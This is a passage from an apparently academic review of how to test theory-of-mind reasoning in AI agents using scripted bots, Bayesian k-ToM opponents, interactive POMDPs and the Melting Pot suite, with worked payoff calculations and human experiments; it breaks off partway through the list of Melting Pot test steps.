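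Some bots are on the border between scripts and adaptive opponents. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) describes a Rock, Paper, Scissors bot that counts how the player's moves follow one another. After Rock, for example, the player can stay with Rock, go up to Paper or drop down to Scissors. The bot assumes that the player's most frequent kind of change will come next and plays the counter. Its rule is fixed, but it uses the counts to estimate what the player will do. A player who keeps the same counts can work out what the bot predicts and beat its counter, which is order-1 reasoning. Players in Wang and colleagues' study generally did worse against adaptive bots like this than against fixed-rule ones.

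Copying is a simpler rule, and an agent can beat a copying opponent without recognizing that it copies. If the hider always copies the seeker's last choice, a seeker that never changes its choice wins every round after the first. In one two-player Bach or Stravinsky scenario in Melting Pot, the partner imperfectly copies the focal agent's last choice. A Bach fan that always chooses Bach therefore does well, even if it never observes what its partner does.

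A script that changes in the middle of a match is a better test of attention. In one Chicken scenario, the partner plays dove for a while and then switches to hawk. If the switch comes halfway through 50 rounds, with the payoffs from the previous section, a player that tallies all past moves will still have seen at least as many doves as hawks in round 50. It therefore plays hawk throughout and earns 125 points, the same as a player that always chooses hawk regardless of its partner's moves. A player that opens with hawk and then does the opposite of its partner's last move makes one mistake, at the switch, and earns 173 out of a possible 175, although it remembers only one move. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, models detected a change of strategy within a few rounds but adapted less well than people.

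### Scripts that punish and forgive

More interesting scripts respond to how the focal agent treats them. Most of the examples here come from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in Melting Pot. Two players who both cooperate earn 3 points each, and two who both defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. Agapiou and colleagues trained neural networks to follow the rules, so their bots can deviate from them. Exact versions would give a focal agent these totals over 50 interactions:

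| Co-player's rule | Always cooperate | Always defect | Best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 150 | 250 | 250 |
| Always defects | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 54 | 150 |
| Win-stay/lose-shift | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Defects for ever after one defection | 150 | 54 | 150 |
| Defects for ever after two defections | 150 | 58 | 152 |
| Defects for ever after three defections | 150 | 62 | 154 |
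| Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat | 0 | 50 | 145 |

The last column leaves out the gain from defecting just before the end, which is only possible if the agent knows when the end will come. In Melting Pot the agent doesn't know, because after 1,000 time steps, each further block of 100 steps has a 10% chance of being the last.

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. According to the documentation of Axelrod, a Python library of strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it won the first tournament of such programs and was described as the simplest entry. It is also easy to do well against, since unconditional cooperation is the best reply. In Chicken, however, alternating between hawk and dove does better against tit-for-tat than always playing dove. The alternating player earns 5 by playing hawk against the bot's dove, then 2 by playing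 dove while the bot copies the hawk. That averages 3.5 per round, compared with 3 for always playing dove.

Agents that retaliate do worse against a tit-for-tat bot when noise is added. Suppose the bot defects in a tenth of the rounds in which it would normally cooperate. If the focal agent also plays tit-for-tat, one slip makes the two take turns defecting, and a second slip during that cycle makes both defect for the rest of the game. The focal agent averages about 90 points over 50 rounds, compared with 135 if it ignores the bot's moves and always cooperates. Agapiou and colleagues recommend forgiveness, but a high score doesn't show whether an agent is forgiving the bot or not paying attention to it.

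The bot that exploits until punished is the hardest of these to beat by habit. An agent that always cooperates gets nothing. The best play is to defect once, accept a 0 in the next round while the bot copies that defection, and then cooperate. An agent that plays strict tit-for-tat punishes the bot, but then each copies the other's defections and the agent earns only 49 points. A simple rule of thumb avoids this and earns 142 points. The agent cooperates first, answers a first-round defection with a single defection, and cooperates from then on.

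Some scripts are almost useless in a particular game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) lists 13 scripts for cooperation games, including a version of win-stay/lose-shift that cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. With the payoffs above, an agent that always defects against this script alternates between earning 5 and 1, for an average of 3, the same as an agent that always cooperates. The list also includes tit-for-tat and "mirror", which are the same after the first round. An agent that never defects can't tell tit-for-tat from a script that always cooperates or one that would retaliate for ever.

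### The cost of finding out

An agent may have to provoke a scripted opponent to learn which script it follows. The eight-player versions of these games in Melting Pot include a mixed group of bots that defect forever after k defections, where k is 1, 2 or 3. (This k is unrelated to orders of reasoning.) Suppose a focal agent plays 50 interactions against one such bot, with each value of k equally likely. The agent knows how these bots behave and how likely each value is, but not which k it faces or when the match will end.

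If it always cooperates, it earns 50 × 3 = 150. It could instead defect once at the start to see what happens, and then make the best reply. If k is 1, the bot defects from then on, and the agent has to defect too:

5 + 49 × 1 = 54

If k is 2 or 3, the bot keeps cooperating and the agent goes back to cooperation:

5 + 49 × 3 = 152

One exploratory defection gives the agent an average of (54 + 152 + 152)/3, or about 119 points, which is about 31 fewer than the 150 it would get without exploring. A second defection would lower its expected score further, because k is then equally likely to be 2 or 3, and the agent would end with 58 or 154 instead of a certain 152. If p is the probability that k is 1, one exploratory defection raises the expected score only when 54p + 152(1 − p) is more than 150, or p is below about 2%.

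An agent that knew k in advance would score 150, 152 or 154, for an average of 152. Perfect knowledge of the rule is worth only 2 points more than cooperating out of habit. The score is therefore almost useless for telling whether an agent has identified the rule, and agents that try to identify it lose points. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related case. In tournaments where each round had a 10% chance of being the last, the more advanced Gemini model did better against win-stay/lose-shift than the basic one. It did so because it cooperated more with all its opponents, so the improvement doesn't show that it recognised this one.

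The calculation changes if the bot might be an unconditional cooperator, which an agent could exploit for 250 points. Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, point out that no learner can play optimally against both this bot and one that retaliates for ever after a single defection. An agent can tell them apart only by defecting, which ends cooperation with the second bot for the rest of the match. If these are the only two possibilities, defecting to find out is worthwhile when the probability of an unconditional cooperator is above 49%. The right choice therefore depends on which bots the tester has put in the pool, which the agent usually cannot know. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that although constant defection is optimal against an unconditional cooperator, an agent unsure of its partner could reasonably cooperate until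 the partner defects. Such an agent would earn 150 points out of a possible 250 against an unconditional cooperator, and a tester who looked only at the optimum would mark it down despite its reasonable strategy.

*How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1998) proposed an agent that handles this problem explicitly. It holds a probability distribution over possible models of its opponent and values each action by its long-run contribution, including what it reveals about the opponent. A tester can also make exploration more worthwhile by letting the agent play several matches against the same kind of bot, as Chakraborty and Stone do. A mistake in the first match then lowers the agent's score only in that match, while a discovery can raise its score in all the later ones. With five matches, an exploratory defection in the first is worthwhile if the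 probability that the bot cooperates unconditionally is above 16%. The later matches also give the tester a better measure of whether the agent has learned the bot's rule.

### Why a script needs no theory of mind

Agapiou and colleagues describe some of their scripts in mental terms. The bot that exploits until punished "tries to take advantage" of the focal agent, which has to "persuade" it to stop. But the script can be reproduced exactly with a switch that flips when the focal agent defects. It doesn't represent what the focal agent believes or will do next, so there are no beliefs for the focal agent to infer.

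Chakraborty and Stone make this point mathematically precise. If an opponent's move depends only on the last m rounds, its whole strategy can be written as a table that gives the probability of each move after each possible history of m rounds. For the focal agent, the current history is a *state*. The agent acts, the opponent's move is drawn from the table, and the new round replaces the oldest one in the history. This is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of a single agent acting in an environment with fixed rules. A round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible outcomes, so there are 4ᵐ states, which is 4 for a memory of one round and 64 for a memory of three. Their algorithm fills in the table as it plays. It treats the opponent as certain to make the most favourable move in any state it hasn't yet seen, which encourages exploration. Bots that retaliate for ever don't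 fit a fixed memory of m rounds, because older defections still affect their moves, but keeping a running count of defections solves that.

To beat a script, an agent therefore needs at most to infer which rule the script follows, and often it doesn't need to infer even that. Simple lookup tables can also do well against large collections of strategies. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports that one strong strategy, a lookup table over three past moves, emerged in fewer than ten generations of training.

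Wang and colleagues found something similar when they searched for short programs to predict how people and language models play Rock, Paper, Scissors. Every program they selected kept a record of which actions had succeeded and another of the bot's past moves. The record of the bot's moves was a simple tally for people, while for GPT-5.1 it depended on more of the recent history. None of the programs modelled what the bot might expect from the player. Wang and colleagues call such players level 1, which corresponds to order 0 in the k-ToM numbering. The programs are only hypotheses about how the players choose, as Wang and colleagues say, but they fit the data well without any recursive reasoning. So the paper's suggestion that these results may point to a general advance in theory of mind seems premature.

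A good reply to this argument is that attributing goals may be the most compact way to predict something that merely follows rules. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. People predict a chess computer by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing its code. In the same way, "it will take whatever it can get away with" summarises the exploiting bot and suggests what it might do in situations the player hasn't seen. An agent that predicts the bot like this is mentalizing, even if the bot has no mind. The reply seems right, so an agent that beats a script may be mentalizing. But an agent with a table of past moves would get the same score, so the score isn't evidence of theory of mind.

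Transfer to unfamiliar rules would distinguish the two. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat. Two descriptions fit everything it sees: the co-player copies the last move, or the co-player wants points and won't let itself be exploited. The game then changes to Chicken, where cooperation becomes dove and defection becomes hawk, and the agent plays hawk. If the co-player copies, it will play hawk next. If it wants points and expects another hawk, it should play dove, which earns it 2 instead of 0. The agent's next choice shows which move it expects, because the best response to dove is hawk and the best response to hawk is dove. The tester has to use the choice the agent makes before seeing the co-player's reply, because after that the agent can start a new tally of the co-player's moves.

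If the co-player is tit-for-tat, an agent that assumes it wants points will do worse. The agent may keep playing hawk, expecting its partner to yield, and earn 0 every time, while an agent that has learned the copying rule can alternate and average 3.5. A script can therefore penalise mentalizing. Even a partner that does want points might answer hawk with hawk to build a reputation for toughness. A tester can reduce this problem by making the critical round the last one and telling both players so.

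Psychologists have studied whether people transfer what they learn about an opponent to a new game. In *Transfer of learned opponent models in repeated games*, participants played different games against the same computer agent, which could reason about them to a limited depth. *Transfer of Learned Opponent Models in Zero Sum Games* (Guennouni and Speekenbrink, 2022) also studied transfer using computer agents with limited depth of reasoning. Successful transfer would rule out the explanation that people learned only a table of particular moves, such as "after rock, play paper". It wouldn't rule out an abstract rule such as "it plays whatever beats my last move", which involves no beliefs and also works in a new game. To test for such a rule, the new game must be one where the rule and the opponent's goal lead to different predictions. Xie and colleagues similarly ask for future tests with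 opponents that offer the same simple cues, but against which reasoning about beliefs and reacting to patterns eventually lead to different actions.

### What scripts are good for

Scripts are most useful as controls. An agent that can't beat a 70/30 coin may have misread its role or failed to track the history, so its losses to an adaptive opponent are weak evidence about its theory of mind. For this reason, Xie and colleagues include a biased coin and win-stay/lose-shift among their opponents. Testers can also turn an adaptive opponent into a script by recording its moves in one match and replaying them to another agent. The recording makes each move as often as the original did but doesn't respond to the player. If an agent does equally well against both, it may rely more on patterns in the moves than on anticipating the opponent's reactions.

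With a scripted opponent, the tester can also calculate the best possible score. Wang and colleagues plotted win rates between those of a random player and an "oracle" that has access to the bot's rule. Against the 70/30 coin, a seeker that always chooses 1 averages 20 points over 50 rounds, while one that flips a fair coin averages 0. Luck can hide this gap in a single match, but not in an average over 20 matches.

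Scripts also make tests repeatable. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* gives this as a reason for using them, saying that every model faces identical opponent behaviour. Only the rule is identical, though, because a conditional script's replies differ once the agents' moves differ. But if the script is deterministic, any difference between two matches must begin with the agents. A tester can also restart a match from the middle. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* takes the recorded games of 21 people against the counting bot, restores the bot's counts as they stood after round 100, and uses a different procedure to choose the moves from there.

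## Building opponents that reason about the player

Testing recursive mentalizing requires an opponent that predicts what the focal agent will do and acts on that prediction, which a scripted opponent does not do. The tester sets the depth of the opponent's reasoning. A short hide-and-seek calculation shows how this works.

Suppose the players choose between left and right, and in ten rounds the hider has hidden on the left seven times. An order-0 seeker estimates the chance of left from this tally. It adds one imaginary round of each kind, so that a short record never makes it certain:

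(7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 8/12 ≈ 0.67

It looks left, where it expects to gain 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.33 points on average.

An order-1 hider predicts what this seeker will do. The seeker's estimate is based on the hider's own record, so the hider can calculate the same 8/12. It concludes that the seeker will look left and hides on the right. An order-2 seeker repeats the hider's calculation and looks right, although the hider has been there only three times in ten. An order-3 hider predicts this too and hides on the left.

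To build a working opponent from this, the tester has to decide what an order-0 player does, whether a deeper player assumes that others reason to one depth or considers several possible depths, and how it learns from their moves. The main formal models differ on these points.

### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

The simplest models come from economics. In one standard guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average is about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If they all work that out and guess 33, the best guess is about 22, and so on down to 0.

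In a *level-k* model, a level-0 player chooses at random or follows some simple rule, and every other player assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, write this as

πₖ₊₁ ∈ BR(πₖ)

where πₖ is the strategy of a level-k player and BR means "a best response to". In a *cognitive hierarchy*, a level-k player instead assumes that the others are spread over all the levels below k. The usual assumption is that levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ:

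f(i) = e^(−λ) λⁱ / i!

A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below it but leaves out players at its own level and above. It therefore gives level i the weight f(i) / [f(0) + … + f(k − 1)]. With λ = 1.5, the two models give these guesses:

| Level | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (on average) | 50 (on average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
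| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

For example, a level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy gives level 0 a weight of 0.4 and level 1 a weight of 0.6. It expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that.

The shares in the table are close to the ones the economist Colin Camerer and his colleagues estimated from people's choices. *Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) reports those estimates as around 20% at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. If a population followed the cognitive hierarchy with λ = 1.5, the average guess would be about 33.5 and the winning number about 22.3, so a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would lose.

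These models describe how deeply a player thinks about a game, but in their basic form they don't describe how it learns from an opponent's moves. Zhu and colleagues add a simple kind of learning. Their agent starts with a guess about λ, in the form of a Gamma distribution with parameters a and b, and revises it after m rounds to

λ′ = (a + k₁ + … + kₘ) / (b + m)

where kᵣ is the level at which the opponent played in round r. If a = 3 and b = 2, the first estimate is 1.5. Four rounds at level 2 raise it to 11/6, or about 1.8. But the formula takes the opponent's level in each round as known, and a single move rarely reveals it.

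### Why one move cannot reveal depth

In hide-and-seek, the moves repeat as the depth increases. Take the record above, in which the hider chose left seven times in ten, and suppose the seeker looked left four times. An order-0 hider then expects the seeker to look right and hides on the left. If every deeper player assumes that its opponent is exactly one order below, the choices are:

| Order | Seeker looks | Hider hides |
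|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left | Left |
| 1 | Left | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Left |
| 4 | Left | Left |
| 5 | Left | Right |

Each player's choices repeat every four orders of reasoning, so a seeker that looks left might be using order 0, 1, 4 or 5, or might simply prefer the left.

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the moves repeat every three levels if the level-0 players on both sides start with the same move. If they start with Rock, level 1 plays Paper, level 2 plays Scissors and level 3 plays Rock again. If the two sides start with different moves, for example because their records differ, each player's moves repeat every six levels.

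A player can also lose by reasoning too deeply. Against a level-1 player that plays Paper, level 2 wins with Scissors. Level 3 expects a level-2 opponent, so it plays Rock and loses. Level 4 plays Paper and ties. In the hide-and-seek table, an order-0 seeker loses to hiders of orders 1 and 2 but beats hiders of orders 3 and 4. A tester who used only a rigid order-3 hider could therefore mistake an order-0 seeker, which only keeps a simple tally, for a very deep reasoner.

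The remedy is for the opponent to estimate the other player's depth instead of assuming it. *Combining the Projective Consciousness Model and Virtual Humans to assess ToM capacity* (2021) demonstrates this with simulated agents. An order-2 agent first treated an order-0 agent as order 1. It then inferred the other agent's true order from its behaviour and got a better outcome on the next trial. This is a single demonstration, but the k-ToM model applies the same idea in every round.

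### The Bayesian k-ToM learner

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau designed k-ToM agents for repeated games between two players who each have two options. An order-0 agent tracks how likely its opponent is to choose each option, and assumes that this probability can drift. Suppose the opponent chooses option 1 with probability s(x), where

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The number x, called the log-odds, is 0 when both options are equally likely, and larger when option 1 is more likely. The agent keeps an estimate μ of x and a variance V, which measures its uncertainty. The published code by Enevoldsen and Waade, who wrote a version of the model in the programming language R, updates them after each round as follows:

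V_new = 1 / [ 1/(V + v) + s(μ)(1 − s(μ)) ]

μ_new = μ + V_new × (c − s(μ))

Here c is 1 if the opponent chose option 1 and 0 if it chose option 2, so c − s(μ) is the error in the agent's forecast. The *volatility* v is how much the agent expects x to drift between rounds.

Suppose option 1 is left, and the agent starts with μ = 0, V = 1 and v = 0.135. If the opponent chooses left, V becomes 0.88 and μ becomes 0.44, so the agent's estimated probability of left rises from 50% to 61%. A second left raises it to 68%, and then a right lowers it to 56%. Because v is above zero, the agent never becomes certain, and recent moves count for more than old ones. If v were close to zero, the estimate would approach the plain frequency of past moves, like the tally in the hand calculation.

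The agent then has to choose a move. Let q be the probability it gives to the opponent choosing left, and let Δ be the expected payoff of choosing left minus that of choosing right. For a seeker that gains or loses one point per round, Δ = 2(2q − 1). The agent chooses left with probability

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ))

This is called a *softmax* rule. The *temperature* τ controls how noisy the choices are, so an agent with a very low temperature chooses the better option almost every time, and one with a very high temperature chooses almost at random. With q = 2/3 and τ = 0.37, a seeker looks left 86% of the time. An order-1 hider that knew this would hide on the right 98% of the time and gain about 0.69 points per round. If a win were worth 1 point and a loss 0, the same seeker would look left only 71% of the time, so a tester who changes the payoffs can also change how noisy the opponent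 is.

An order-1 agent has to estimate its opponent's volatility and temperature. It runs a copy of the order-0 program with the players' moves swapped, so the copy learns from the agent's own choices. The copy's forecast of the agent's next move is the agent's estimate of what its opponent expects. When the copy mispredicts the opponent's move, the agent adjusts its estimates of volatility and temperature.

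From order 2 upwards, the agent must also work out how deeply its opponent reasons. An order-2 agent considers orders 0 and 1, an order-3 agent considers 0, 1 and 2, and so on. After each round, the agent takes these steps:

1. It checks how probable the opponent's move was under each possible order, and raises the weight of the orders that predicted it best.
2. It adjusts its estimates of the opponent's settings under each order, changing them more for the more probable orders.
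3. It runs a copy of an opponent of each order on the latest moves and finds what the copy would now do.
4. It averages these predictions according to the weights and chooses its own move with the softmax rule.

The weights follow Bayes' rule. If w_j is the weight on order j, and p_j is the probability that order j gave to the move the opponent actually made, then

w_j(new) = w_j p_j / (w₀p₀ + w₁p₁ + … + wₖ₋₁pₖ₋₁)

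Suppose an order-2 seeker gives equal weight to orders 0 and 1. Its order-0 copy would hide on the left with probability 0.8 and its order-1 copy with probability 0.3, so it predicts left with probability 0.55. If the hider chooses left, the weight on order 0 rises to 0.8/1.1, or 73%. If the hider chose left twice more and the copies' predictions stayed the same, the weight would reach 95%.

An order-k agent can't represent an opponent of its own order or higher, so it will misjudge such an opponent however long they play. Its estimate of a focal agent's order is also unreliable. Devaine and colleagues found that in competitive games, k-ToM agents tended to classify reinforcement learners as order 0, even though these learners respond to rewards and don't track their opponent's moves directly.

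The model also looks only one round ahead, so a k-ToM hider will never give up a point now to create a false expectation it can exploit later. It can therefore test whether a focal agent anticipates an opponent that is modelling it, but not whether the agent can detect a deception that takes several rounds.

### Planning with nested beliefs

The *interactive POMDP*, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi set out in a 2005 paper, can handle longer plans. An ordinary POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of one agent that cannot see the full state of its environment. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible states, updates it after each observation, and plans several steps ahead. The interactive version adds the other agent to what is uncertain. If S is the set of physical states, and Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁ is the set of possible models of agent j nested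 l − 1 levels deep, then agent i reasons at level l about the combined states

ISᵢ,ₗ = S × Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁

A model of agent j can include what j believes, what it can do and observe, and what it wants. After each step, agent i uses each model to predict what j did, checks the predictions against its own observations, and works out how j's beliefs would have changed.

This would suit a household task in which each agent sees only some of the rooms. The focal agent would have to consider where an object is, where its partner thinks it is, and what the partner saw on its way through the kitchen. A k-ToM agent can't represent this directly, because it assumes that both players see every move.

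This kind of recursive reasoning takes a great deal of computation. If an agent considers up to M models at each level, nesting them l levels deep means solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level and three levels, that is about a thousand. Even one POMDP can be very hard to solve, and Zhu and colleagues point out that some versions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Their framework uses an approximation that calculates how valuable each action would be if the agent knew the opponent's level, then averages these values across the possible levels. This takes much less computation, but the agent never chooses an action just to learn more about its opponent, so the exploratory defections described in the previous section would have no value for it.

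Researchers who use nested models often have to decide what to leave out. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017) studies a repeated trust game in which an investor sends money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. An earlier version of the model allowed investors only levels 0 and 2, and trustees only levels 0 and 1, to keep the computation manageable. The 2017 version went up to level 4 for investors and level 3 for trustees, and no higher because levels above 4 didn't seem to produce qualitatively new behaviour. It also cut the longest planning horizon from seven steps to four, to free up computing power for another feature of the players.

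### Running the opponents in software

Testers can use ready-made k-ToM agents from tomsup, a free Python package that Peter Waade, Kenneth Enevoldsen and colleagues introduced in 2022. The package also includes simpler strategies and a tutorial on using the agents as opponents in experiments. The tester chooses the payoffs and the agent's order, role, and settings such as volatility and temperature. According to tomsup's *k-ToM Functions*, one function updates the agent's internal state in each round, and another returns the probability that the agent will choose option 1 and the probability that its opponent will. The tester can record both probabilities before either player moves.

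An alternative is VBA, the MATLAB toolbox that Devaine and colleagues used for their analyses. The tomsup documentation describes the Python version as notably faster. Both packages suit games with two players and two options, but Rock, Paper, Scissors and larger games need other software. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes one candidate, a programming language called memo with built-in commands such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". Programmers can combine these to describe any number of agents and levels of nesting. Cognitive scientists use memo mainly to model how people reason about one another, so a tester would have to build and check a game opponent from scratch.

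A deeper k-ToM agent has much more to keep track of. Xie and colleagues, who used tomsup for their hide-and-seek benchmark, needed 2 numbers to describe the internal state of an order-0 opponent, 13 for order 1 and 37 for order 2. Order 0 needs only a mean and a variance. The larger counts fit a simple pattern, in which an agent stores 11 numbers about each lower order, as well as the complete state of its copy of that order:

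- order 1: 11 + 2 = 13
- order 2: 2 × 11 + 2 + 13 = 37

The 11 numbers would be the weight on that order, its predicted move, and three numbers for each of the three settings the agent estimates. If the pattern continues, order 3 would need 85 numbers, order 4 would need 181, and order 5 would need 373.

Computation grows even faster than memory. To see how each hidden setting affects an opponent's predicted move, the code by Enevoldsen and Waade changes the setting slightly and runs the copy again. An order-k agent that estimates two settings for each opponent has to run the learning program 4ᵏ times per round, which is 16 times for order 2 and 1,024 for order 5. A computer can easily handle this for a few 50-round matches, but the computation becomes substantial in large simulations.

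A tester should save the opponent's full internal state, not only its forecast, because two opponents with the same forecast can learn differently from the next move. With the volatility used above, a new order-0 agent and one that has played hundreds of rounds might both put the chance of left at 50%. After seeing one left, the new agent moves to 61% and the experienced one to about 58%. Xie and colleagues also confirmed that opponents showing the same probability could update differently, and they recovered the correct beliefs by rerunning the exact program from its starting state.

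Researchers also have to record the settings. In one series of experiments, Xie and colleagues used a volatility of −2 and a temperature of −1. The program treats these as logarithms, so the actual values are e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, as in the examples above. Someone who read −1 as the temperature itself would build a different opponent or fail to build one.

### What greater depth is worth

The benefit of raising an opponent's order depends on the game and on the other player. In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine and colleagues had agents of orders 0 to 4 play each other in every combination, both at hide-and-seek and at "battle of the sexes", which has the same structure as Bach or Stravinsky. They ran 500 simulations of each pairing and compared the total payoffs after 512 rounds.

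In hide-and-seek, the deeper reasoner always won on average. An order-0 agent playing an order-1 agent was nearly always wrong about its opponent's next move. But the deeper agent's advantage shrank as the gap in order widened, because a deeper agent has to consider more possible opponents and estimate more hidden settings, which makes its predictions less accurate. An order-4 opponent therefore takes fewer points from an order-0 player than an order-1 opponent does. This problem is milder than that of rigid reasoners, which can lose outright if they reason too deeply, but it means a tester can't assume that raising k makes an opponent harder to beat.

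In battle of the sexes, by contrast, two order-0 agents or two order-1 agents failed to coordinate, but pairs of different orders did well. Order-1 agents playing with a deeper partner earned the most. Depth beyond order 2 brought no further benefit.

The beliefs behind this success were often wrong. When two order-2 agents played together, one usually came to treat its partner as order 0, and the other treated its partner as order 1. Both were wrong, but their errors were compatible, so they behaved like an order-1 and an order-2 agent and coordinated well. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, two agents of the same order usually each took the other to be one order lower, and their predictions were no better than chance. An agent can therefore score well in a coordination game, and even predict its partner's moves accurately, while being wrong about how its partner reasons.

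Devaine and colleagues also simulated evolution by letting the more successful types of agent become more common. When all the games were competitive, the deepest reasoners took over. When they were all cooperative, the population settled into a mixture of order-1 and order-2 agents. Adding reinforcement learners and agents that always played the game's equilibrium strategy changed little except in short games. Devaine and colleagues suggest that these results could explain why people's recursive reasoning is limited, without assuming that deeper reasoning is costly for the brain. The argument relies on two very simple games and leaves out social preferences such as fairness, so the simulations are stronger evidence about how these programs perform than about how human minds evolved.

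In a 2013 simulation study of four competitive games, Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij also found diminishing returns from deeper reasoning. Agents of orders 1 and 2 clearly outperformed agents that reasoned less deeply, but going from order 2 to order 3 helped much less. Like k-ToM agents, their agents could fall back on simpler reasoning when that predicted the opponent better.

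Orders 0, 1 and 2 are a sensible starting set for a test. Holding back higher orders lets the tester check whether an agent's success carries over to opponents it hasn't met. The orders should also behave differently in the chosen game. According to Devaine and colleagues, k-ToM agents of every order defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so as opponents in that game they are no more informative than a script that always defects.

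Even in hide-and-seek, deeper opponents' choices follow patterns that a player could learn without recursive reasoning. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, a companion paper to *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) simulated k-ToM agents against a random player and used a simple statistical model to predict the agents' choices from both players' past moves. An order-0 agent tended to copy its opponent's moves, and an order-1 agent tended to alternate its own. The model predicted 86% of choices correctly for the most predictable order and 72% for the least predictable. The random player wasn't trying to exploit the agents, so the patterns might be weaker in a real match. But a focal agent that beats an order-2 opponent over many matches may have done so by learning such patterns.

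### People against k-ToM opponents

*The Social Bayesian Brain* also tested whether people play differently when they think their opponent has a mind. In one condition, participants played hide-and-seek, looking for a character behind a wall or a tree. In the other, they chose between two slot machines. They had 1.3 seconds for each choice and then learned which option had been correct. The computer ran the same four programs in both conditions: a random sequence that favoured one option 65% of the time, and k-ToM agents of orders 0, 1 and 2.

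The laboratory did not allow researchers to lie to participants. For hide-and-seek, the experimenters therefore seated a group in one room and told them they would play "against four different players", without saying who those players were. The computer then told each participant privately that they were a seeker. Nobody expressed suspicion afterwards.

Devaine and colleagues analysed 26 participants, who played 60 rounds against each program in each condition. Their score was the number of correct choices minus incorrect ones. They averaged +1.79 per game in hide-and-seek and −1.28 at the slot machines. In hide-and-seek they gained points against every program except the order-2 agent, against which they were about even. At the slot machines they beat the biased sequence, were even with the order-0 agent, and lost to the agents of orders 1 and 2.

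The difference is statistically significant but small, with participants choosing correctly in about 51.5% of rounds in one condition and 48.9% in the other. Participants weren't especially good at simple learning either. Always choosing the favoured option against the biased sequence would have earned an average of 18 points. In hide-and-seek, the average scores against all four programs add up to only about 7, and none was clearly negative, so participants must have scored far below 18 against the biased sequence.

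Devaine and colleagues conclude that the social story led people to mentalize, and that this helped them against opponents that were modelling them. People did equally well against the biased sequence in both conditions, which makes it less likely that they were simply more motivated in hide-and-seek. The largest difference between the conditions was against the order-1 agent. Scores on separate tests of memory, self-control and empathy didn't explain who did well.

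But the experiment doesn't firmly establish that the story helped more against mentalizing opponents than against the others, because the analysis found no significant interaction between the story and the type of opponent. Everyone also played hide-and-seek before the slot machines, with other tasks in between, so tiredness could have lowered their slot-machine scores. That effect might have been larger against opponents that were hard to predict than against a biased sequence. A study that varied the order of the conditions would show whether order affected the results.

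Later experiments used the same kinds of opponent with other groups. In *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*, 24 autistic adults and 24 comparison participants each played 16 games of 60 rounds, twice against each of the four programs under each story. *Reading wild minds* applied the method to seven primate species. A human experimenter hid a piece of fruit in one hand, and the animal had to guess which one. The experimenter followed either a biased sequence or the choices of an order-0 or order-1 agent.

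The two-story design would also work for language models. A tester could run the same k-ToM program under two prompts, one describing a rival player and the other a pair of slot machines, with the same payoffs and feedback. If a model did better under the rival prompt, but only against programs that were modelling it, this would suggest that the prompt had changed how it reasoned. If it also did better against the biased sequence, a simpler explanation would be that it had understood the rival prompt better. The tester would have to run the conditions in separate sessions so that the record of one game didn't affect play in the other.

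## Testing against trained strangers: the Melting Pot suite

A k-ToM opponent suits a game with two players and two options. But in traffic or in an office, an agent deals with several others at once, sees only part of what they do, and has its own work to finish. Scripting every movement of eight co-players would take a very long time, so researchers at DeepMind and Google built Melting Pot, a suite of games in which agents meet strangers trained with reinforcement learning.

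*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) explains the suite's purpose with the example of a self-driving car company. The company can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars therefore have to handle many situations, cope with drivers they have never met, and do well if every car on the road behaves as they do.

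### From a substrate to a score

A *substrate* is the physical world and rules of a game without its inhabitants, including the map, the objects, what each action does and what earns points. The *background population* is a set of co-players, called bots, that the researchers trained beforehand and held back for the test. A substrate with some of these bots in it is a *scenario*. Leibo and colleagues compare the bots to the pictures that researchers hold back for testing image-recognition software.

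A test has four steps:

1. Researchers train a group of agents on the substrate, for as long as they like and by any method. Nobody tells the agents the rules. In most substrates an agent sees a coloured image of the 11 × 11 squares around it and has to discover what earns reward.
2. The tester fills some of the places in a scenario with agents from this group, the focal agents, and the rest with bots that they have never met.
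3. The players complete an episode, usually of at least 1,000 time steps. The focal agents can remember what has happened so far, but they can't use it to retrain.
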